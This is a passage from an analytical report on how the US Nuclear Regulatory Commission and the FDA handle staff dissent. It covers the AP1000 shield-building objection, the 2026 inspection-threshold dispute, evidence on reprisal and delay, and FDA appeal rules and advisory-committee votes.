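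Thomas Bergman, the division director responsible for the safety evaluation, answered on the same form. He accepted that the disputed sections were not very ductile, but argued that they did not need to be. In Westinghouse's calculations, the wall did not bend permanently in the earthquake the design had to withstand. When the company modelled loads about three times as large, the damage began in the ductile sections, which limited the load on the brittle sections to well below their strength. A separate analysis found that an aircraft would not break through the disputed part of the wall.

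Bergman pointed out that the concrete code was not a legal requirement and that its writers had not had steel-and-concrete walls in mind. Westinghouse could use another method if the result was acceptably safe. He granted that Ma's changes would produce a more robust building, but the regulations did not require it.

Bergman's best argument is the safety margin, because the brittle sections never come close to breaking if the models are even roughly right. He was less convincing about the models. He wrote that the agency had no basis for rejecting the results without specific evidence that they were materially wrong. An applicant normally has to prove that its design is safe, but on this point Bergman largely left it to Ma to prove the models wrong.

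Bergman credited Ma and other staff with improving the original design. He also agreed to clarify the section on the high-load analysis, as Ma's supervisor had suggested. The disputed walls stayed as they were, and Bergman recorded that the non-concurrence "remains in place". On December 3, 2010, the NRC released an edited version of the exchange that left out what Westinghouse considered proprietary.

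The staff's paper on the proposed rule to certify the design was ready a month later, according to an NRC list of documents. In 2011, further calculations raised new questions about the shield building. Westinghouse had to resolve them before the agency could finish the certification, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC*. The questions may not have concerned the brittle sections, but the design clearly needed more work after the staff had defended it against Ma.

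The NRC then certified the design, and Ma filed a differing professional opinion in 2012. In NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*, he called the certified building unsafe and asked for thicker, more ductile walls and a new connection between the roof and the water tank. He also called the agency's conclusion about aircraft illogical. After the panel reported, the office director asked for a supplementary report before deciding. Ma appealed the decision.

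Ma's second objection took much longer to reach the public. The NRC asked Westinghouse in October 2017 to identify proprietary material in the file, and the company replied in July 2018, about six years after Ma had filed. Ordinary operation of an AP1000 would not show who was right, because only a severe earthquake or impact would test the wall.

### The 2026 threshold for inspection findings

Inspectors at American reactors regularly find lapses by the operator, such as a calculation error or a missed evaluation, and must decide whether each is "more than minor". If it is, they describe it in a public report and grade its safety significance, with green as the lowest grade. Operators must correct minor lapses too, but inspectors do not routinely report them.

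Inspectors had long used screening questions that left much to their judgment, such as whether a lapse could lead to a more significant safety concern. According to King, the NRC's regional offices issued different numbers of green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013. Training in 2015 made the offices more consistent, but its effect was fading as inspectors left.

The staff proposed a stricter test, under which a lapse would normally count as more than minor only if it had an actual effect. Examples would include an unplanned shutdown or safety equipment that could not have done its job. A lapse that reduced a safety margin but left the equipment working would usually be minor. Under the same proposal, resident inspectors would check how well each plant's operator finds and fixes its own problems, replacing the team of inspectors that visits every two years to do this.

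Someone filed a non-concurrence about the threshold while King's paper, SECY-26-0014, was collecting sign-offs. The sign-off block shows a "non-concur" for the head of Region III on October 7, 2025, so at least one of the four offices that manage the inspectors opposed the draft. The block does not show who wrote the objection. King's paper mentions the objection only briefly. The paper became public on February 18, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), without the text of the objection or the reply.

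The main public account of the argument comes from a commissioner's vote, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, which cites a "staff differing view" that appears to be the same objection. The objector worried about the combined effect of raising the threshold and dropping the team inspection. NRC inspectors record small lapses, and the agency responds more strongly as problems get worse. If inspectors recorded fewer small lapses and no team checked how the operator handled them, a plant could decline until something serious happened.

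Marzano (2026) wrote in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that engineering inspections mostly produce findings of very low significance because they look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that has already failed. That is a good reason to keep recording lost safety margins, but Marzano voted for the new threshold because he thought it would make inspectors more consistent.

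The formal reply to the non-concurrence is not public, but the staff published their general reasoning in the NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*. They argued that the old system misled the public because a harmless calculation error and a broken safety pump could both be green findings. They had considered the risk that a strict test would make repeated failures and shrinking margins harder to track, but operators would still have to correct every violation, and the NRC would keep its resident inspectors at each plant and its annual engineering inspections.

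The staff also made changes after hearing from colleagues. The final test covered all kinds of inoperable equipment, some of which an earlier draft had left out. Inspectors could still report a new or recurring problem, or a large loss of margin, if headquarters agreed. Public reports would list noteworthy repair and correction records for lapses below the threshold, so that later inspectors could check them. The staff did not say which changes, if any, came from the non-concurrence, but several address the kind of problem its author apparently had in mind.

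The commissioners approved the new threshold on March 25, 2026, and *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records their instructions. They kept the team inspection but made it smaller and narrower, and reduced it to once every three years. King had reported that no team inspection in ten years had produced a finding above green. Crowell answered that the teams' purpose was to judge whether an operator's own system for catching problems worked, and cited the differing view in support.

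The objection may have helped save the team inspection, but the commissioners had other reasons to keep it. Wright wrote in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the Commission had debated this inspection several times in seven years and that he still saw value in a fresh outside look. Weaver also wanted to keep it, although he thought the new threshold would not weaken oversight (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

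The commissioners also cut back a safeguard that the staff had relied on. The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, and the commissioners changed it to once every three years. That averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 under the old program. Crowell and Marzano had both wanted to keep the inspection annual. When the staff publicly answered concerns about the combined cuts, they listed the annual inspection as their first reassurance, so the approved program was weaker on this point than the one they had defended. The commissioners' instructions did not require the staff to revisit the objection in light of the change.

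The new threshold took effect on May 18, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Marzano had asked the staff to make sure public reports included information on how operators corrected lapses. But for minor violations, the NRC inspection manual states only that inspectors "may" list the relevant documents.

It is too early to tell whether the objector was right. The staff plan to finish a review of the program by December 2028, and the commissioners also ordered a broader assessment of the combined changes. The new threshold should reduce the number of findings even if plants get no safer, so reviewers will have to interpret that number carefully. Crowell wanted reviewers to examine how operators handled the lapses that now count as minor, but the commissioners' instructions do not specifically require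 this.

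## Use, delay and reprisal in the nuclear program

### How often staff object formally

NRC staff rarely use the formal procedures. The 47 cases that the 2002 reviewers read came in over about eight years, or roughly six a year. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, estimated from the serial numbers on published files that staff filed fewer than a dozen DPOs a year. King's 2026 figure of about ten cases or fewer a year included non-concurrences. Lochbaum reports that 3,404 employees answered a staff survey in 2009, so well under one percent of the workforce files a case in a typical year.

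A low number of cases is hard to interpret. Supervisors may be good at settling arguments in conversation, or staff may have stopped expecting a fair hearing. Nobody can count the disagreements that colleagues resolve during ordinary work. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, warned NRC managers not to judge the procedures by the number of cases, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

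Fear seems to keep some employees from filing. In the Inspector General's 2015 staff survey, about 62 percent of employees said they would be willing to use the formal procedures and about 15 percent said they would not, according to NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Of the unwilling group, 82 percent cited concern about negative consequences. Those who cited it make up about one in eight employees, probably several hundred people. Most of them may never have had anything to object to, but fear could still be preventing more objections than the agency receives.

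### What objectors said happened to them

The best-known evidence about how objectors fare is a survey by the NRC's Office of Enforcement of people who filed non-concurrences between 2007 and 2013. The agency released the results in June 2014, after Senator Edward Markey cited them at a hearing. Three quarters of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, 25 percent thought they had lost promotions, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

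The NRC blacked out the number of respondents when it described the survey again in 2018, but it cannot have been large. If staff objected then at the rate King described in 2026, the two procedures together produced at most about 70 cases in those seven years, and some of the objectors probably did not reply. Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post defending the program, pointed out that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are most likely to answer such a survey.

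Both criticisms are fair. The survey shows that some objectors believed they had suffered for objecting, but not what share of all objectors did. It could also understate the problem if the people who fared worst had already left the agency. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could compare the answers with personnel files. The NRC later wrote that respondents "believed" filing had hurt their evaluations, a more careful claim than the one in the headlines.

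The NRC Office of the Inspector General's 2010 *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* examined actual ratings and confirmed several cases in which an objector's score dropped in the rating period right after filing. It could not establish that the objection caused the drop.

A lower performance rating after an employee files an objection may have an innocent explanation, but it would be stronger evidence of reprisal at an agency that rates nearly everyone highly. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) quotes a former NRC employee as saying of the agency, "Everyone ends up excellent or outstanding." The employee was speaking at a June 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors. The agency could test for reprisal by comparing how objectors' ratings changed after filing with how similar colleagues'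 ratings changed over the same period. At ten cases a year, it would need about a decade of records to get a useful sample.

The 32 percent figure is harder to interpret because most objectors lose, and people who lose an argument often feel that nobody listened. Nuke Power Talk argued that the original decision will usually survive because several specialists have already examined it from different angles. But under the disclosure standard that NRC managers proposed in 2000, even an objector who loses should believe that the decision-maker understood the point. About two thirds of these respondents did not think the agency had fully considered theirs.

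The agency's public response was mild. In a blog post, NRC (2014) wrote that most employees knew about the process and would be willing to use it, and called the negative feedback the most useful part of the assessment. It promised better training and clearer expectations for supervisors who receive objections. A spokesman also pointed out that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had objected to a staff paper on renewing reactor licences a second time and still had his job. His example probably did little to reassure junior engineers, who have much less standing to protect them.

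### The 2018 reprisal study

Renee Pedersen, who had managed the dissent procedures for many years, finished a broader inquiry shortly before she retired. In *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (Pedersen, 2018), she looked for ways to reduce both reprisal and the fear of it. She worked with a group from the personnel, civil rights and legal offices, the Executive Director's office and the staff union. She drew on two decades of staff surveys, exit surveys, the 2010 audit and two surveys of people who had filed objections, including the one published in 2014.

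The staff surveys showed large improvements over the long run.

| Statement | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% agreed (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% agreed (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% agreed (2012) | 49% |

The figures for the first two statements had improved by 2009 and had not changed significantly since. In 2015, one in five employees had heard of someone who received a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Among people who left the agency between 2014 and early 2017 and answered its exit survey, 7 percent said fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave.

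Pedersen concluded that the data did "not conclusively identify that reprisal is pervasive" or that the NRC had a chilled work environment, though they showed room for improvement. But the agency had never collected the data that could have settled the question. Its surveys of all staff had not asked employees whether they had personally experienced reprisal, and no office kept a central count of complaints. Pedersen asked the Inspector General, three other offices and the union for their numbers, and arrived at about five reports in three years. She could not tell whether some were duplicates or how any of them had ended.

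Five reports could mean that reprisal was rare or that people did not dare report it. Pedersen thought some employees might distrust the available channels, since the Inspector General could refer a complaint to the managers accused in it. Officials looked into all of the roughly 30 complaints a year made under the agency's anti-harassment policy. But that policy covered matters such as race, sex and age, so an engineer harassed by colleagues over a technical objection could not use it.

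The NRC had much better procedures for the companies it regulates than for its own staff. It received about 150 allegations a year of discrimination against people who had raised safety concerns, mostly at nuclear plants, and investigated about 40 of them. The agency had historically treated a plant as potentially needing management's attention when 20 percent or more of its employees feared retaliation. According to Pedersen, about 20 percent of the NRC's own employees thought speaking up could bring reprisal.

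Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the NRC therefore had a chilled work environment by its own definition. He was right on the wording, since the definition requires only that more than one person sees managers as suppressing or punishing concerns, but nearly all large organizations would meet it. The comparison with the 20 percent threshold is a stronger argument, since the agency had acted on similar numbers elsewhere. In an earlier post, Lochbaum had noted that 70 percent of workers at the Davis-Besse plant felt free to raise concerns while the NRC was keeping the reactor shut, partly because of the plant's safety culture. In the NRC's own 2012 survey, 69 percent of staff were willing to use the dissent procedures. The questions were different, so the similarity is suggestive at most.

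The agency blacked out the survey results for people who had filed DPOs because, it said, so few had filed that readers might work out who had said what. Lochbaum obtained one of the pages anyway. From percentages such as 11 and 22, he inferred that nine people had answered the 2013 survey. In the 2016 survey, every answer was either 0 or 100 percent, which could mean that only one person responded. All of the 2016 respondents said they had experienced a negative consequence, but this may be one person's experience.

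Victor McCree, then the Executive Director, welcomed the study in June 2018 and ordered staff to carry out more than half a dozen recommendations, Utility Dive reported. The working group also recommended a neutral fact-finding process for allegations of retaliation, which would address the problem of managers investigating themselves. In a 2019 law, Congress required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out McCree's instructions.

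Morale later fell sharply. The NRC ranked first among medium-sized federal agencies as a place to work between 2007 and 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023, according to Lutz and Cole. The ranking measures general engagement, so it is only loosely connected to reprisal. Some of the people who described punishment in the 2014 survey had filed their objections while the agency ranked first, so an organization can evidently be pleasant for most of its staff and still treat its few objectors badly.

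### The case for speed

Delay is the complaint best supported by the agency's own records. Non-concurrences have typically taken 59 business days, or nearly three months, and the agency has not always met its 135-day goal for DPOs. Some participants at the 2025 workshop remembered cases that lasted years.

Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures from interviews, written comments and earlier reviews. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who had to answer them worried mostly about time and staff hours. Harrison then checked the concerns against the NRC's tracking systems, which confirmed that cases were slow but contained no data on the other complaints. The NRC could therefore measure the managers' main concern much more easily than the objectors'.

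But speed also matters to objectors. Diablo Canyon kept running for the nearly 14 months between Michael Peck's filing and the rejection of his appeal. If Peck had been right about the danger, a faster answer would have mattered a great deal. Resolving a non-concurrence quickly also gives colleagues less time to resent the person holding up their document.

Harrison proposed leaving the procedures open to everyone but varying the effort spent on each case. The Federal Aviation Administration limits similar objections to serious operational or legal concerns and substantive flaws, and the NRC's senior managers largely agreed that they should not copy that limit. Under Harrison's proposal, a decision-maker could answer a DPO without a panel if the DPO repeated an old issue and added nothing new, and if the earlier review had been thorough. A simple new issue might need only one reviewer. The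 2023 procedure adopted some of these ideas, including smaller panels.

Congress applied similar pressure in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing that directed the NRC to assess ways to improve its oversight, including a change to the DPO process that would keep any effect on decisions and schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". A May 2025 executive order on reforming the agency added broader pressure for efficiency.

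Participants at the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's workshop agreed that the procedures were valuable. One said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO." But they thought the agency had historically given every DPO the same weight, so trivial cases took experts away from more important work. They added that some objectors did not expect to change the outcome and only wanted their view on record. Those objectors may not need a full panel, and a short written reply might satisfy them.

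Lutz and Cole recommended borrowing from a procedure that NRC inspectors use for questions about a plant's licence. Inspectors can stop work on such a question if they determine that its safety significance is very low and record why. They can reopen it if new information appears.

The workshop's membership probably influenced its emphasis. Of the 26 former NRC roles that Lutz and Cole list for participants and interviewees, 20 were commissioners or managers and only three were engineers or risk analysts. In Harrison's data, managers were the most concerned about efficiency. A workshop of former objectors might have prioritized more independent panels over shorter deadlines.

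### The March 2026 revision

The NRC then set much tighter targets, which King described to Nuclear News.

| Procedure | Before | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | Typically 59 business days | 11–15 business days |
| DPO | Goal of 135 business days | 11–21 business days |

The agency plans to save time partly by having employees work only on an objection until they finish reviewing it. Previously, they reviewed objections on top of their normal duties. This is the most convincing part of the reform, because it could shorten a case considerably by removing waiting time, without reducing the hours anyone spends on the analysis.

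It is unlikely to account for the whole reduction in DPO times. Under the 2023 goals, the panel's report alone could take 75 business days, and having more people available would not speed up all of that work, because a panel may have to wait for a new calculation or an outside expert's answer.

King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. To show that the targets were realistic, he cited two trial runs that averaged 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they show little about how a DPO panel would perform. Better evidence would include how often objectors appeal under the new schedule and whether they think the reviewers understood their argument.

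The NRC also checks whether it has already addressed an issue and, if so, will not spend new resources on it. This is reasonable when an employee files the same complaint repeatedly. But some employees lose a non-concurrence and then file a DPO on the same concern, as both Peck and John Ma did. If the agency counts its reply to the non-concurrence as having addressed the issue, the DPO may offer them very little.

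### Who decides what is significant

According to Nuclear News, the largest saving comes from a new screening tool that ranks each objection by its safety significance. The agency will devote more resources to higher-ranked objections. King acknowledged why managers want this, saying that many of the disputed issues "are not all that safety significant."

Few people would object to scoring objections by significance when both sides agree about the stakes. If an engineer thinks a guidance document is badly worded but accepts that no plant will be less safe, a short reply is enough. But in the cases with the best public records (the relief valves, the AP1000 shield building and the 2026 inspection threshold), the two sides disagreed about the stakes. A screener could have scored any of these objections as low in significance only by siding with management before the review began.

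A screening tool might well have ranked Peck's objection low, because he argued mainly that Diablo Canyon was violating its licence, not that it posed an immediate danger. But he was questioning the method the plant's owner had used to judge that danger, and a risk score based on a disputed method is a poor guide to how much attention the dispute deserves.

At the workshop, a former commissioner said, "Risk is in the eye of the beholder." Participants also described long-standing friction between NRC staff who rely on fixed safety requirements and those who estimate the probability of accidents. If the screening tool relies heavily on probability estimates, it could favour the second group in every case.

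King's description leaves open who will assign the rank. The objector would have an incentive to overstate the urgency, and the manager defending the decision would have an incentive to understate it. In 2018 Harrison suggested that the Office of Enforcement should assess significance together with the objector and relevant experts, and then advise the decision-maker. That seems better than leaving the rank to either side. The NRC would also need to record the rank and the reasons for it in the case file, as inspectors do when they drop a licensing question, so that the objector could challenge a low rank and later readers could compare the rank with what happened.

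### Objecting during the current reforms

The NRC introduced the faster procedure while rewriting much of its rulebook under pressure from the White House. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reported that President Trump had fired a commissioner and required a White House review of draft rules. If the White House and the NRC cannot agree on a significant rule, the president decides. Three current officials said anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. A White House spokesperson responded that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades and that experienced NRC staff were carrying out the president's reforms.

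These changes affect the dissent procedures most directly through King, whom the NRC promoted to Executive Director after firing his predecessor. King and a legal adviser from the Department of Energy both sit on a steering committee that proposes regulatory reforms, according to two people familiar with the agency. Since King hears DPO appeals from the offices that report to him, an engineer who objects to part of the reform could end up appealing to someone who helped plan it. Objections to the reforms can still reach the commissioners, as the one about the inspection threshold did.

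Job insecurity may discourage people from objecting at all. The NRC lost more than 10 percent of its staff in the year before Camacho's report, through buyouts, resignations and dismissals. Pedersen's 2018 study cited research showing that employees fear retaliation more when they are worried about schedules or keeping their jobs, and she thought an earlier round of restructuring at the NRC might have that effect. If formal objections fall in 2026, it will be difficult to tell whether staff had fewer concerns or were more afraid of losing their jobs.

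Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, both Democrats, asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, for the dissents on these reforms in a letter sent on September 18, 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published. They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the overhaul and questioned whether the agency had studied the combined effect on safety. They also requested management's replies to the dissents, the commissioners' votes and the safeguards advisory committee's letters on the same changes, and asked what evidence would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

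The letter gave the agency 15 days, until October 3. Kaptur and Murray wrote as the senior minority-party members of their panels, who can generally request documents but not compel an agency to produce them. Unlike the NRC's timing figures, the files could show how many objections the reforms had drawn and on which subjects, whether reviewers working to the shorter deadlines had engaged with the technical arguments, and whether managers had changed any of the drafts in response.

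## How the FDA records disagreement and uses advisory committees

FDA reviewers can record disagreement in documents they already have to write, whereas an NRC engineer who wants a formal answer to an objection has to start a special procedure. An FDA statistician who thinks a drug's trial failed explains why in the statistical review, which goes in the file with the other reviews. The FDA also hears disagreement from advisory committees of outside experts, who meet and usually vote in public.

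### What goes into the file

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, sets the minimum contents of the file behind an FDA decision. The file must include the recommendations of the employees who handled the matter, and these must "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution" (text from FindLaw). An employee working on the matter may also add a memorandum of personal views. Someone who worked on it earlier may do the same if doing so doesn't delay their other assignments.

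A reviewer who recommends against approval is therefore doing the assigned job and doesn't have to announce a dispute. This probably makes it easier to disagree than at the NRC, but the reviewer also gets less of a response. Unless the reviewer appeals, the main reply is whatever the decision-maker writes in the closing memorandum.

The drug center's "Equal Voice" policy asks teams to seek "alignment", which the FDA defines as general support for a decision. Managers are not allowed to press staff to change their views, and a reviewer can align with an approval despite having recommended against it. The word could still mislead a later reader, because a memorandum that says the team aligned doesn't show how many members would have refused the drug. To find out, the reader has to look for the individual documents, as with the NRC's signature blocks.

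FDA staff who speak for a discipline must work with their own managers to make sure their position fits that discipline's policies. So if a statistician's superiors disagree with the statistician, the person deciding on the drug may hear only the superiors' view in meetings. The file should still record the disagreement, because the policy tells staff to document a dispute even when neither side is the decision-maker.

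### Appeals within the centers

A second regulation, 21 CFR 10.75, allows a supervisor to review an employee's decision at the request of the employee or someone outside the agency, or on the supervisor's own initiative, according to Chan Robles' *Internal agency review of decisions*. A company seeking approval and a reviewer who opposes that approval can therefore both use the regulation.

The drug center has a written appeal process based on this rule. The objector signs a dispute statement describing the disputed position, the change they want and their reasons. Once the statement is in the file, nobody may alter or remove it, including its author. The manager one level above the decision-maker then rules on the appeal in writing. If the dispute involves more than one discipline, that manager should also consult managers of equal rank in the other disciplines.

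The regulation, which FindLaw's *Internal agency review of decisions* reproduces, limits an appeal to information already in the file. The drug center counts even a new analysis of old data as new information. The rule stops a manager from overturning a decision on evidence that the original decision-maker never saw. It also means that an objecting reviewer who finds a better way to analyse a trial during the appeal has to take it back to the person who already ruled the other way.

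For urgent and serious cases, staff can go straight to the center director, who takes advice from a temporary panel. The objector applies to the center's ombudsman, who handles disputes, and may suggest at least three panel members, one of whom should get a seat. Screening, forming the panel, its review and the director's ruling add up to about 50 business days, compared with the NRC's 2023 goal of 135 for a differing professional opinion. The drug center tested an earlier procedure of this kind under the NRC's name in 2004, according to FDA's *Documenting Differing Professional Opinions and Dispute Resolution* (2004).

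The center director has a great deal of control over this route. The director helps the ombudsman judge whether a case is serious enough, appoints the panel's chair, and makes the decision. But if the ombudsman refuses a case, the objector can appeal, which the NRC's 2023 directive doesn't provide for.

The center for vaccines and gene therapies has its own procedure. According to the FDA, the center's director has 30 calendar days to address a dispute that reaches that level.

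### The appeal to the commissioner

An objector who loses before a center director has 10 days to appeal to the agency level, under a staff guide last changed in 2021 (FDA, 2009). The agency's chief scientist chairs a review board that includes ombudsmen from all the centers. The ombudsman from the center in dispute presents the case but does not join the deliberations.

The board asks whether the center followed its own procedures, whether it considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the objector had a chance to raise concerns at every appropriate level. If the answer to each is yes, the center's decision stands. Otherwise the chief scientist recommends sending the case back to the center. The board should finish by day 60 and the commissioner should rule by day 90.

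The board does not decide whether a drug works, so an objector who received a full hearing but a wrong answer has little to appeal unless the center overlooked some of the evidence. The NRC's current appeal is nearly the reverse because it focuses on technical flaws. Neither agency clearly hears complaints about both process and technical flaws at the last stage. If an objector wins at the FDA, the case goes back to the center that rejected the objection.

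Work on the application normally continues while a center considers a dispute. Under the guide, the center director can postpone the decision only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and the delay itself would not harm public health. The second condition will be hard to meet when a drug is meant for a fatal disease with no good treatment, because the delay would harm patients if the drug turned out to work.

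The drug center's policy and the agency guide both forbid retaliation, and the guide also refers staff to federal whistleblower law. Neither document explains how the FDA would investigate a complaint of retaliation.

### What the public can read

The NRC decides case by case whether to release a dissent, but for new drugs, Congress added a publication rule to the main drug approval statute in 2007 (21 USC 355(l)). After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish the action package within 30 days. The package must include a summary review that notes disagreements within the review team, describes how they were resolved, and explains any non-concurrence with the review's conclusions. The FDA must publish this summary within 48 hours of approval unless it needs to redact parts of it.

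The same provision treats a scientific review as the reviewer's work. Once a review is final, neither management nor the reviewer may alter it, so a director who approves a drug despite a negative review has to respond to it in a separate document. The rule doesn't cover drafts, so a supervisor can still press for changes before the review is final.

This provision requires the FDA to publish its reviews when it approves a drug, but not when it refuses one that a reviewer wanted to approve. Outsiders can therefore study approvals over internal objections much more easily than refusals over internal objections, which may make the agency look more permissive than it is.

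### How advisory committees work

Most voting members of a committee are scientific or medical experts, and the committees also include patient, consumer and industry representatives. Permanent members generally serve for several years, while temporary voting members join particular meetings for their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, 2024). The FDA decides whether to hold a meeting. It also typically writes the questions for the committee, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2024).

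Advisory committee votes rightly do not bind the agency. FDA reviewers spend months with the data, while a committee typically meets for a day, and agency officials remain responsible for the drug afterwards.

The wording of a question can make a vote hard to interpret. In 2019 the FDA asked its cancer drug committee whether approval of selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, should wait for the results of another trial. The committee voted 8–5 to wait, and the FDA approved the drug anyway. A member could have voted to wait while expecting the drug to deserve approval eventually, so the vote was a much weaker objection than an 8–5 vote that selinexor did not work would have been.

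*Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the explanations that members of the cancer committee gave for 990 votes between 2008 and 2022. About 9 percent of the explanations described the choice as difficult. The paper estimates that members had difficulty about 4 percent of the time when the FDA asked directly whether to approve a drug, about 9 percent when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 19 percent when it asked whether to withdraw an approved use.

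One member who believed a drug should be approved still struggled with the wording of the benefit-risk question, even though it seems almost interchangeable with the approval question. The study shows that wording affects how hard people find a vote, but not how often different wording would have changed the result.

The order of voting also matters. Until 2007, committee members voted one after another and gave their reasons as they voted, so later voters knew what earlier ones had chosen. Since then, they have voted at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent after the change. It also found that discussions covered more topics and that members directed more of their questions to each other.

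The researchers found that the broader discussion accounted for most of the drop in unanimity, more than members no longer copying earlier voters. They think members who can't wait for a colleague's vote have more reason to question that colleague beforehand. Drugs that committees recommended under the new system were also less likely to leave the market later for safety or efficacy reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious warning. That result is less certain because the study compares drugs from before and after a single date, so other changes in drug regulation could have contributed.

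### A count and an argument

A committee vote gives the decision-maker a number that anyone can understand. It also attracts attention because the public learns the result at the meeting, before the FDA decides. After a committee voted almost unanimously against the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA's later approval looked like an override even to people who had never read an FDA review.

The vote count doesn't show how confident each member was. One member of the cancer committee explained a vote by saying, "It was 51-49 in my head", but that vote counted as much as one from a colleague with no doubts. Members' spoken explanations help, and nearly all of the votes that Greenberg and colleagues studied came with one, but these explanations are short and come at the end of a long day.

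Other specialists can check the argument in a signed review against the data, and a decision-maker can answer it point by point, as Thomas Bergman did with John Ma's objection to the AP1000 shield building. But a review does not show how many equally qualified people would agree with its author, and a manager can dismiss a lone reviewer as unusually strict. The public normally sees the review only after the approval. Overriding a review is therefore less embarrassing than overriding an advisory committee's vote, although the review makes it easier to judge whether the override was a mistake.

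Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, wanted committees to focus less on what he called "gladiator votes" and more on discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate*. Committee members seem to disagree. In FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 87 percent of 30 participants gave voting the highest rating for importance. The sample is small, and people who take the time to vote may overrate it. But dropping votes would remove the simplest way for outsiders to notice when the FDA overrides a committee.

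### How often the FDA departs from a vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on a new drug at 219 of these meetings. They favoured approval at 149, opposed it at 66 and tied at four.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved within a year | FDA approved by November 2022 |
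|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later repeated. After one year, the FDA had gone against 15 percent of positive votes and 12 percent of negative votes. By late 2022, it had approved nearly all the drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed.

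In most of those 20 approvals, the FDA probably did not overrule its advisers on the same data. Among drugs eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for a company to produce new evidence. The eight approvals within a year of the vote are a better estimate of how often the FDA rejected its advisers' view of roughly the same data.

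The FDA usually didn't take the new evidence back to the committee, so nobody knows whether the members would have changed their minds. It did ask committees again about six drugs they had first opposed, and they supported all six the second time. The agency may have chosen those six because their evidence had improved the most.

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), seems to show the opposite. It examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee.

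Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, counted 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than its advisory committee. In 48 of them, the FDA initially did not approve a new product that the committee had supported, but it later approved 29 of these products. The FDA was more lenient in 21 cases. Twelve of these concerned safety measures, such as a new warning, that the FDA had not adopted within a year. Only the remaining nine were approvals against a committee's advice, eight for new products and one for a new use of an existing product.

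The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting after a year, when many products that committees had supported were still waiting for approval. With longer follow-up, most of those products were approved, as were more of the drugs that committees had opposed. In both samples, the FDA promptly approved a product despite a negative vote only about once a year.

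Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to go against a vote when the committee was divided, which suggests that officials look at the margin as well as the majority. They found no link between committee members' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA. Conflicts could still have affected the votes, since the agency might have agreed with a biased committee.

Overall, Daval and colleagues found that 88 percent of FDA actions matched the committee's vote. This does not prove that committees persuade the agency. They point out that advisers may be good at predicting the FDA's decision, or that the FDA may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants.

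### Fewer meetings, and who sits on them

The rate of agreement covers only the questions that the FDA chose to put to its committees. Drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in both 2020 and 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

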